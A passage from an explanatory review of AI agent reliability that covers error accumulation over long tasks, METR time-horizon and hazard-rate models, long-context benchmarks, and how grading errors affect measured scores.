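To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the context contributes to the decline. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were nearly perfect at turn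 100 after a correct history, but they still got worse after a faulty one. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which made them write out intermediate reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct results, or because the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so that each turn started afresh. Hiding older turns from a model without thinking also helped. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results, because the checks used up the context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

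Thinking also allowed models to do many more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which answered directly, managed no more than six words. Among the thinking models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Under the independent-error model, the success rate per step is about 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 99.99% for GPT-5, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step produces an 18-fold difference in length.

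The single-turn test measures length better than depth, because a model could in principle add the numbers in parallel. The researchers repeated it with multiplication of small matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices, and thinking helped substantially, as it had with addition.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. The researchers read records of failed agent runs on three benchmarks and judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They acknowledge that judging which steps in a failed run were correct is subjective.

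### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave their puzzles to thinking models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They collected 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and compared Claude and DeepSeek with versions that answered without thinking. The versions without thinking did as well or better on small puzzles and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both versions fell to almost zero. As puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the thinking models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The paper suggests that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

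*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the tests confused limits on reasoning with limits on output, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. These were in River Crossing, where actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be left with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, but the test still marked models wrong for failing it. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases in a revised version. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

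The objection about output limits is valid for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens at an assumed ten tokens per move. The prompt asked models to write complete lists of moves in their reasoning as well as in the answer, and two copies would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens. The revised paper excludes puzzles with more than 12 disks. However, the output limit cannot explain the failures on eight disks, where a solution takes only about 2,600 tokens and the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

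The independent-error model does not explain the collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks. If "nearly perfect" means solving the 31-move puzzle 95% of the time, its success rate per move was about 99.8%, and with independent errors it would have solved eight disks about 66% of the time. Instead, correct solutions almost disappeared from its reasoning at eight disks. It also made its first error within 50 moves on 12 disks, but only after more than 100 moves on ten. The error rate per move must therefore depend on the size of the whole puzzle.

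Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues see this as further evidence of weak reasoning. Sinha and colleagues attribute it to errors in execution. They argue that the models already had the correct plan, since they followed it for many moves before making a mistake. The two groups largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether following a long procedure counts as reasoning.

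Execution errors alone cannot explain the failures, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed at River Crossing after about four moves. Each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas River Crossing requires a search for moves that keep everyone safe. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may also have seen few River Crossing puzzles in training. Either way, a River Crossing puzzle with 11 moves was harder than a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 31. This supports the argument in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues accept that puzzle size is mainly useful for comparing versions of the same puzzle.

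The researchers did not let the models use tools. A short program can print the solution for any number of disks, so a model that fails at eight disks by hand might solve 15 with code. These are different capabilities, and both are worth knowing about. The collapse points were also measured on models from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how far later models can get.

### A constant rate of failure per human minute

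Real tasks rarely come with a list of steps to count. METR describes its time horizon as the amount of serial human labor that a model can replace, which suggests using minutes of human work as the steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success on a task of t minutes is then

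P = 0.5^(t / h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Ord compares h to the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks should succeed on 49% of two-hour tasks.

The model has one parameter per agent, while METR's curve has two, a horizon and a slope. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) for every agent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes Kwa and colleagues had estimated. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data were.

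The human results fitted less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph combined people of different ability.

#### The test on Claude Opus 4.5

In METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be 0.322 × 289, or about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, less than a third of that. Even the lower end of METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon, 110 minutes, would give an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. This comparison is not a formal test, because the 27-minute estimate comes from a fitted curve and has its own margin of error.

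One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) replaced Ord's constant-rate curve with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k for how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1. This convinced Ord to give up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he puts k at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

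With k = 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is 0.322^(1/0.6) × 289, or about 44 minutes, which is much closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too long. Predicting 27 minutes would require k to be about 0.48, between the typical values for agents and people. Ord had expected an unusually low k for this model, but the estimate was similar to those for other agents. He found this puzzling and thought it might be due to noise.

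#### Differences between tasks of equal length

The gap can also arise when the failure rate is constant within every task. Suppose that 40% of tasks are hard for a model and 60% are easy, and that its half-life is 30 minutes on the hard tasks and 18 hours on the easy ones.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 54% | 98% | 80% |
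| 289 minutes | 0.1% | 83% | 50% |

This invented mix reproduces both of METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5. The average success rate falls quickly at first because the model soon fails nearly all the hard tasks, then slowly because its remaining successes are almost all on easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. On many two-hour tasks, GPT-5 either succeeds on every attempt or fails on every attempt, which suggests that tasks in METR's suite differ greatly in difficulty.

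*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that whenever METR's curve gives an 80% horizon of at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mix of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly that curve. Claude Opus 4.5 meets this condition, with a ratio of 0.09. Failure rates that rise within each task can also produce the curve if the tasks differ enough. A Weibull k below 1 is therefore not evidence that agents become more reliable as they work through a task.

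Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate stays constant during the task. If it does, the chance that two separate runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on an equally hard task twice as long. Zhao therefore compares the curve for one success with the curve for two. The curves should be exactly one doubling of task length apart if the rate is constant, further apart if it falls, and closer together if it rises.

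In METR's data, none of Zhao's main analyses showed a gap clearly larger than one doubling, so there was no sign of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the original suite, including Claude Opus 4.5, the gap was clearly smaller than one doubling when Zhao compared runs from different batches. Results were less consistent on the newer suite, where the gap was clearly smaller for nine of ten strong models on all tasks, but for none of the ten on tasks that METR had timed with real people.

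Zhao's test assumes that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. If difficulty for AI grows faster than human time, the result would look like a rising failure rate even if agents never became less reliable during a task. The paper is also a preprint by a single researcher, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and writing. The paper gives good reason to doubt that failure rates fall, but weaker evidence that they rise. The best evidence for a rise within a task is still the running-total experiment, in which thinking removed the effect of earlier mistakes.

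The meaning of an 80% horizon also depends on how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a random task of that length. The 80% horizon is shorter for random tasks because the very hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For what is probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for the average task and five minutes for a random one. In a reply, METR's side gave 42 minutes by METR's own method and said that this method is closer to measuring random tasks.

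Ord's original model predicts 103 minutes from the 320-minute horizon in METR's revised suite. This is close to Moss's 110 minutes for an average task, as expected if unusually hard tasks caused most of the gap. However, this is only one model, and Moss's method and METR's disagree by a factor of eight about random tasks.

Chance in the choice of tasks could also explain part of the gap. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that the suite has few tasks for the range it covers, so the kinds of task that happen to be common at one length strongly influence the results. A few half-hour tasks that a model always fails could lower its 80% horizon while barely changing its 50% horizon.

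The choice of curve matters even more when the required success rate is higher. Ord reports that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve.

### Added reasoning layers in professional tasks

The independent-error model implies that each added dependent step makes a task harder. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried this in financial analysis using *VADE*, a system of AI agents that builds tasks with checkable answers from company filings and other public documents. The researchers took tasks already solved by the model that built them, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, and added layers of reasoning, each of which needed the result of the one before.

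Only 27 of 88 designs for adding layers passed a review of their structure, and the researchers ended up with six extended tasks. The longest went from five layers to eight. The model reached the correct core conclusion in all 12 runs on these tasks, although VADE's screening had predicted success rates between 17% and 78%. On one task, the solving time rose from 188 to 297 seconds, so the extra layers added work without causing errors.

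This result is compatible with the independent-error model if each layer is easy enough. At 99% success per layer, going from five layers to eight lowers the chance of success only from 95% to 92%, and 12 runs are too few to detect such a small drop. Even with a true failure rate of 20%, 12 independent runs would have a 7% chance of showing no failures. The experiment does show that adding a few layers does not reliably make a task hard for a strong model.

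Comparing tasks with different numbers of scored items gives a clearer test of whether errors are independent. An answer passes only if every item is correct, so with independent errors, very few answers would pass tasks with many items. Chen and colleagues found that six models together passed 40.3% of finance tasks with five or six items. Under independence, this implies about 85% success per item and a pass rate of only 3% on tasks with 21 items. The actual pass rate for tasks with 21 or more items was 33.0%.

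Errors in these tasks therefore tend to occur together, as they would if one wrong decision about the data spoiled several items. Selection may also explain some of the result. VADE screens out tasks rated as easy, so the short tasks that remain are probably harder than most short tasks.

The tasks became harder when the model had to make a choice that changed the conclusion, such as which version of a disclosure applied or whether an accounting adjustment had already counted the same amount. The researchers built new tasks around five such choices, drawn from questions the model had previously got wrong. These were the first of their new tasks on which the model reached a wrong core conclusion, though the trial covered only four tasks and eight runs.

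## Context length and what makes long inputs hard

The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues suggested that input length alone can cause errors, even when everything in the input is correct. But inputs of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty, and researchers have begun to measure the causes.

### What a context window guarantees

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can process in one call, including the instructions, the documents, the record of earlier steps and the model's own reply. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan et al., 2026) compares context windows with the lengths of books. GPT-5.6 Sol's window of 1.05 million tokens can hold all of *War and Peace*, which is about 753,000 tokens in English. Claude Opus 4.5's window of 200,000 tokens is too small for *Great Expectations*, which is about 245,000.

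The same number of tokens holds different amounts of text in different languages. *LC-Eval* (Jubair, Omayrah and colleagues, 2025) found that most models used about 1.3 tokens per English word but between 2.0 and 2.35 per Arabic word. A 128,000-token window therefore holds about 100,000 English words but only about 55,000 to 64,000 Arabic words. Models also split the same text differently, so a test at "128,000 tokens" may be somewhat longer for one model than for another.

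A model with a large context window can accept a long input without an error, but it may not use the right part of it. If a lawyer submits 400 pages of contracts, for example, only a test can show whether the model will find the clause on page 212 and notice that an amendment on page 380 changes it.

Long contexts also cost more. Belcak and colleagues measured three models with public weights and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Users rarely notice because providers usually quote one price per token regardless of input length.

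### Hidden facts and effective context length

The best-known early test of long inputs was the "needle in a haystack", which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester inserts a sentence (the needle) into a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model for the fact in that sentence. The tester repeats this with different text lengths and needle positions to get a grid of scores. Some early versions padded the text with repeated phrases such as "The grass is green", which made the needle easy to spot.

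Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* (2024) that models did worse when the important information was in the middle of the input than when it was near the beginning or end.

RULER, a set of 13 tasks from 2024, tested more than finding one sentence in a long text. Eight tasks were versions of the needle test, and the other five asked models to follow the value of a variable through the text, pick out the most frequent words, or answer questions that required several facts. Its developers used the tasks to estimate effective context length, the longest input at which a model still performs above a stated level. Qin, Barker and colleagues report in *Beyond Context Length* (2026) that for most models, this length was rarely more than half the advertised window.

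A model's effective context length depends on the task and on the required score. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the table below, recall means finding planted facts. In GraphWalks, the model must trace connections through a large network, and in MRCR it must reproduce one particular reply from a long conversation that contains similar ones.

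| Input length (tokens) | Recall | GraphWalks | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 88.2 | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| 16,000 | 83.1 | 67.1 | 54.4 |
| 32,000 | 86.5 | 61.2 | 43.1 |
| 64,000 | 83.5 | 44.8 | 31.7 |
| 128,000 | 52.6 | 24.1 | 19.9 |

If the required score is 60, the model's effective context length is 64,000 tokens for recall, 32,000 for GraphWalks and 8,000 for MRCR. If the required score is 80, it is still 64,000 for recall, but the model does not reach 80 on the other two tasks at any length tested. Part of the drop at 128,000 tokens may occur because the input and the model's reasoning together can exceed the context window.

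### Current models on newer tests

Asking models to find facts planted in a long text no longer distinguishes the best ones from each other. Yen and colleagues tested 30 models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, and leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored near the maximum on these recall tasks even at that length. The researchers therefore built 12 datasets in which the answer does not appear in the text.

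Six of these datasets test state tracking, in which the model applies a series of changes to a starting state. In one, balls lie under cups on 100 tables, the text describes a series of cup swaps, and the model has to report where the balls on one table ended up. The other six test pattern learning, in which the model infers a pattern from many examples. In one, the model has to predict a chess player's next move from a long record of that player's earlier games.

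On the cup task and two other state-tracking tasks, the leading models often did no better than a naive guess. For a task about adding, removing and swapping piles of coins, the naive guess was that the piles had not changed. The open-weight models' recall was fairly stable between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, but their scores on the new datasets fell by as much as 80%.

The decline in state tracking is hard to attribute to length alone, because a longer input also contains more swaps, which give errors more steps to accumulate. Pattern learning is better evidence for the effect of length, because the extra text is mostly more examples, which should make the task easier. Some models did improve at moderate lengths, but scores then fell as the input grew, probably because of its length.

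The results are for models that read the text unaided. Yen and colleagues told them not to solve the state-tracking tasks with code, although a short program could follow the cups perfectly. Thinking models had 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning, and some used them all writing out swap after swap. Doubling the allowance to 32,000 tokens improved results little or not at all. The comparison of leading models is fairly imprecise because it uses 50 questions per dataset.

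Models also still have trouble using information in the middle of an input. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses between fixed options instead of writing free text. All three were least accurate when the sentence they needed was near the middle of the input. The inputs were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long, so the problem can occur far below the limits of modern context windows. The test used a simple type of question that depends on a single sentence, so the results do not show how large the effect is on other tasks.

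### Three properties besides length

Qin and colleagues wanted to know why some questions are harder than others when the inputs are equally long. In October 2026 they published LURCH, a benchmark of 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, including financial reports, novels, scientific articles, code and records of conversations. The inputs range from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, with a median of 103,000. For each question, they measured three properties of the passages that support the answer.

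Evidence scope is the share of the input that the evidence takes up:

Scope = S / L

S is the number of evidence tokens and L is the length of the whole input.

Evidence dispersion measures how far apart the evidence lies. H is the distance from the first evidence token to the last, counting both, so H − S is the amount of irrelevant text between them. Dividing by all the irrelevant text in the input gives

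Dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

Dispersion is 0 if the evidence forms a single block and 1 if it stretches from the first token of the input to the last.

As before, reasoning depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Deciding which of two films came out first has a depth of two, because a model has to look up the years before it can compare them.

Suppose an input of 100,000 tokens has evidence at positions 10,000–10,199 and 60,000–60,299. The two passages contain 200 and 300 tokens, so S is 500 and the scope is 500 / 100,000, or 0.5%. The distance H is 60,299 − 10,000 + 1 = 50,300. Dispersion is (50,300 − 500) / (100,000 − 500) = 49,800 / 99,500, or about 0.50. If the second passage were at 10,300–10,599 instead, H would be 600 and dispersion would fall to about 0.001, but scope would stay the same.

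The dispersion formula uses only the first and last evidence tokens. Nine passages close together and a tenth far away can therefore have the same dispersion as ten passages spread evenly, although a reader would probably find the even spread harder.

#### How the researchers found the evidence

Qin and colleagues started with 323,040 questions from 26 sources. They kept English questions about real documents and removed any that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without seeing the document. If a source didn't already mark the evidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out relevant passages, and they expanded each one to the full paragraph or table. They then kept a question only if a second model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered it correctly three times from these passages alone.

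This check is good evidence that the passages contain enough information, but they may also contain more than is needed, so the true scope may be smaller than the measured one. The check also removes questions that a strong model gets wrong even when given the evidence. Many of those probably required difficult reasoning, so the benchmark may understate how much depth matters.

In the finished benchmark, the evidence for a question makes up a median of 0.66% of the input (its scope). Only 11% of questions have all their evidence in one block, and about 65% have a depth of two or more.

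Depth is the least reliable of the three measurements. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each wrote out the steps from the evidence to the answer, and they agreed on the depth of 65.6% of the questions. The rank correlation between their estimates was 0.48. Two people compared the models' steps for 40 questions. Where the depths differed, one usually preferred Gemini's version, while the other mostly found both acceptable. The researchers used Gemini's estimates throughout.

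### How much the three properties matter

Four models answered every question three times with the full document as input: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. Qin and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to the average scores:

Expected score = sigmoid(T + M + β1·length + β2·scope + β3·dispersion + β4·depth)

T allows for some sources being harder than others, and M for some models being better. The researchers took the logarithm of each of the four measurements and rescaled the results so that one unit is one standard deviation. Each β gives the association between one measurement and the score when the other three stay the same.

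For scope, β is −0.21. An expected score of 85% corresponds to a sigmoid input of about 1.73. If scope rises by one standard deviation, the input falls to 1.52 and the expected score falls to about 82%.

The table shows the change in expected score, in percentage points, when one measurement goes from the 25th to the 75th percentile for its source. The last two columns show the change associated with the same increase in length for questions where the other property is low (25th percentile) or high (75th percentile).

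| Measurement | Change in score (95% interval) | Effect of length when low | Effect of length when high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context length | −1.66 (−2.49 to −0.83) | | |
| Evidence scope | −2.14 (−3.07 to −1.20) | −0.75 | −1.64 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 (−1.84 to −0.36) | −1.13 | −2.01 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 (−2.35 to −0.85) | −1.16 | −1.82 |

Together, the three properties have a statistically significant but small association with the score, although the abstract describes all three as "strongly negatively correlated with model performance". The expected score is only about two points lower for a question with high scope than for one with low scope, and the difference for dispersion is about one point. Adding the three properties to source, model and length reduces the curve's prediction error by just 0.58%.

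The abstract also overstates the combined effect of length and dispersion, saying that performance "degrades sharply" with length when the evidence is dispersed and remains relatively stable when it is not. In the fitted results, longer inputs lowered performance by 2.01 points when the evidence was dispersed and by 1.13 points when it was not. The difference of 0.88 points is probably real (interval 0.32 to 1.45), but a drop of two points is not sharp. For depth, the corresponding difference could be due to chance.

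The true effects may be larger than those in the table, for three reasons. The models scored about 85% on average, so their scores on easy questions could not be much higher. Errors in measuring depth tend to make its relationship with the score look weaker. Depth was also identical at the 25th and 75th percentiles in eight of the 17 sources, so these sources counted as showing no change. In the other nine, the change was −3.02 points.

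Several moderate difficulties can also add up. The 164 questions that were above the median on all three properties, but not extreme on any, scored 5.4 points below the average for their source and model. Questions high in both dispersion and depth did worst, at 8.0 points below average, but 62% of these questions came from SciTrek, which asks models to count, sort and compare information across scientific articles. The result depends heavily on that source. Among high-dispersion questions, the gap between deep and shallow ones was 6.7 points with SciTrek included and only 0.8 points without it.

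Models also differed, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring slightly higher when scope was greater. One possible reason is that evidence is easier to find when it makes up a larger share of the input, which may offset the extra work of combining it.

Qin and colleagues describe their estimates as associations, not causal effects. Questions with dispersed evidence may differ from other questions in unmeasured ways, such as how clearly the documents are written. To show that dispersion itself causes errors, researchers would have to move the evidence and leave everything else unchanged.

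### Similar-looking text and the size of the search

Artificial tasks allow that kind of control. In July 2026, Jain and Velingker published *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*. In the benchmark's basic task, a model gets a list of about 26,000 random "words" and has to find five consecutive words that meet a condition. In the simpler version, each word has to meet its own condition, such as beginning with certain letters. In the harder version, the five words have to be in alphabetical order, so the model must compare neighboring words.

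The researchers kept the synthetic lists at about 128,000 tokens and changed other features one or two at a time. They asked for the longest sorted run instead of any run of five. They added decoys, which are runs that would be sorted if two words in the middle had not been swapped, and scattered them through the list or grouped them around the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the models' reasoning effort set to high.

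| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sorted run of five words | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest sorted run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find a sorted run, with eight scattered decoys | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Find a sorted run, with eight decoys grouped around it | 98 | 70 | 64 |

The last two rows use the same number of decoys and amount of text, yet Claude's score differs by 97 points. This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation across different questions, because the experimenters chose where to put the decoys. Jain and Velingker suggest that grouped decoys form a recognizable region, which shows the model where to look. If so, grouping helps the model find the answer as well as making the decoys harmless.

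Another experiment used shorter words, so that 60,000 fitted into the same number of tokens. GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%, even though the model could write up to 128,000 tokens. So the number of places where the answer could appear matters even when the number of tokens stays the same.

These findings match LURCH's in that length alone is a poor guide to difficulty and scattered information is harder to deal with. But LURCH measures the spread of the evidence, whereas Jain and Velingker scattered misleading text and kept the correct answer in one block. By the LURCH formulas, their tasks have the same scope, dispersion (zero) and presumably depth whether the misleading text is scattered or grouped. The three properties therefore don't capture how closely the irrelevant text resembles the evidence, which is a major source of difficulty.

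The effects also differ greatly in size, perhaps because random words give a model no meaning to help it search. When Jain and Velingker built the task from real documents instead, scattered decoys lowered Claude's score only from 61% to 49%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%, and Gemini rose from 6% to 11%. The collapse seen with artificial lists should therefore not be expected with contracts or company reports.

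Most failures occurred because the model reached its limit of 16,000 output tokens. Raising the limit to 128,000 increased the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 found the sorted run from 62% to 92%. A program could solve every version of the task quickly, so the results are weak evidence of how well agents that can write and run code would do.

### Padding the same question

A tester can separate the effect of length from that of content by asking the same question several times and changing only the amount of irrelevant text around the evidence. BABILong does this by taking short reasoning problems, such as following an object from room to room, and hiding their facts in the text of books. The same problem can be tested with an input of 4,000 tokens or a million.

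Using the same questions at each length lets the tester compare a model's answers question by question. Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly in short inputs and 160 of the same 200 in padded ones. The ten-percentage-point difference cannot be due to harder questions in the long inputs, as it could in a benchmark that uses different documents at each length. The tester should also give the model the evidence with no padding, because a model that still fails has a problem with the reasoning or knowledge required.

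Padding can also test whether dispersion causes errors. The example with two passages in 100,000 tokens had a dispersion of 0.50. Adding another 100,000 irrelevant tokens changes it in a way that depends on where they go:

| Position of the added text | Total length | Scope | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 100,000 | 0.50% | 0.50 |
| After the second passage | 200,000 | 0.25% | 0.25 |
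| Between the two passages | 200,000 | 0.25% | 0.75 |

The two padded inputs have the same length, scope and question. If the model does worse when the padding is between the passages, their separation is a likely cause. If it does equally badly on both padded inputs, length is the more likely explanation. The tester still has to balance the position of the evidence, because text added at the end moves both passages closer to the beginning, where models tend to find information more easily. Some copies can therefore also have text added before the first passage. For future work, Qin and colleagues recommend this general approach of varying the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and reasoning fixed.

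The choice of padding also matters. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compares four kinds of added text of similar length, from unrelated filler to passages about things with nearly the same names as those in the question. For GPT-4.1 and Gemma, accuracy tended to be lower where the names overlapped more (a rank correlation of −0.74). The relationship was weaker for Claude (−0.26). With only four kinds of text, these figures are only a hint, but they agree with the decoy experiments and give a reason to pad with more than one kind of text. Unrelated filler shows the effect of length with the least interference, while similar text is closer to what a real archive contains.

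Failed calls can distort comparisons between context lengths. In the same tests, Claude's service returned an error for about 12% of inputs of 9,000 tokens and about 60% of inputs of 35,000 tokens. The published accuracy figures exclude these calls. If the failed inputs were unusually difficult, excluding them would make long contexts look easier than they are. A tester can at least compare only the questions that received an answer at every length.

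A longer input may also require a longer answer, which has to fit within the output limit. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes a counting test that combines 14 different numbers of items with 17 input lengths from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens. Varying the two separately shows whether a model fails because there is more text or because there is more to count. In one condition, a Qwen model had to find a single item in 100,000 tokens, and it was right in 22 of 30 attempts without thinking and 14 of 30 with it. Of the 16 failures with thinking, 12 came from reaching the testers' limit of 4,096 output tokens, so the lower score does not show that reasoning makes long inputs harder.

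### Taking irrelevant text away

Belcak and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, removing text from the context. They stored long documents as files and let the model read parts of them with standard search and reading commands. They compared this with putting the whole document into the context on seven benchmarks, including RULER and BABILong. With selective reading, Claude Opus 4.5's scores changed by between −0.4 and +40 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose by between 1 and 31 points. The amount of text the models handled did not grow in proportion to document length.

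Some of this gain probably comes from the commands themselves. A search command can find every marked number in a long text without error, which the model given the whole document had to do by reading. Isolating the benefit of a shorter context would require giving that model the same commands. The result is still useful for choosing a system, because it suggests that a model with a modest context window and a good harness may handle a large archive better than one that takes in everything at once.

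Belcak and colleagues also shortened the context during long jobs, using a harness that replaced the conversation with a written summary of the current state after every action. On the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.2% with the summary and 70.0% with the full record, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.4% and 84.4%. Since the tasks were the same and only the context was shorter, this suggests that most of the difficulty of these repairs comes from the work itself rather than the growing record. But for half of the repairs, the full record never exceeded 32,000 tokens with Claude or 18,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the experiment is weaker evidence about jobs long enough to fill a context window.

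## Verifiability and how the method of grading changes the score

The software repairs in that last experiment came with tests, so Belcak and colleagues could score each one automatically. But a repair can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who run the project, and most kinds of work have no such tests. So a score depends on both what the model did and how the grader checks it.

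### What makes an answer easy to check

Verifiability has four parts: whether a correct answer exists, how much work a check takes, how often the check is wrong, and how much experts agree. A completed Sudoku is easy to verify in all four respects, because a program can check it against the rules almost instantly and without error. A mathematical proof is also either right or wrong, but checking it can be slow. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) required more than 500 hours of expert work to grade 1,860 steps of proofs written by language models, or about 16 minutes per step. A short story has no single correct version, and two editors can disagree about it without either making a mistake.

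Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Five graders who use the same faulty answer key will agree perfectly and still be wrong.

### Fully verifiable, ideally verifiable and unverifiable tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, classifies tasks by whether the information that settles the answer exists and whether the model has it. X is the prompt, Y is the target output, and C is relevant information missing from the prompt. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the output in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which the prompt reduces that uncertainty. The reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty that the prompt removes:

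R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

A model produces its output from the prompt, so the output can't contain more information about Y than the prompt does. Majumdar uses this to prove that no model, however large, can exceed R*.

The gap between R* and 1 has two components:

1 − R* = δr + δu

The resolvable gap, δr, comes from missing information that someone could supply, such as a document or a clearer instruction. The subjective gap, δu, comes from information that has no fixed value, such as a reader's taste. The two gaps define three classes of task.

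| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | δr = 0 and δu = 0 | Arithmetic, where the question determines the answer |
| Ideally verifiable | δr > 0 and δu = 0 | A medical diagnosis that further tests could settle |
| Unverifiable | δu > 0 | Creative writing |

Suppose a firm asks for a product name, and eight names are equally likely to be the one it wants, so H(Y) is 3 bits. The prompt rules out four names, which removes 1 bit. A list of existing trademarks, which the firm forgot to attach, would rule out two more, removing another bit. The choice between the last two depends on the manager's taste. R*, δr and δu are therefore all 1/3. Attaching the list would raise the ceiling to 2/3, but no other document could raise it further.

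The classes depend on what counts as the same answer. Thousands of different programs can meet one specification, so a prompt never determines the exact text of a program. Majumdar avoids this problem by treating programs that pass the same tests as equivalent. One could do the same for some writing tasks. If the task accepts any limerick containing the word "teapot", a program could check at least part of the result, even though nobody could predict the exact limerick.

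The taxonomy also covers only the first part of verifiability, whether a correct answer exists. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but no one can check an answer.

As evidence for different ceilings, Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the top five models have similar scores. The best scores are nearly perfect on the mathematics benchmarks but well below the maximum on most of the writing benchmarks. This fits the theory, but faulty grading could produce the same pattern. A grader that rejects a fifth of good answers limits even a perfect model to 80%.

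### False passes and false failures

A false pass is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false failure is a correct answer that it rejects. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define the false-pass rate p as the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false-failure rate f as the share of correct answers that fail. If t is the true success rate, then

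Measured rate = t(1 − f) + (1 − t)p

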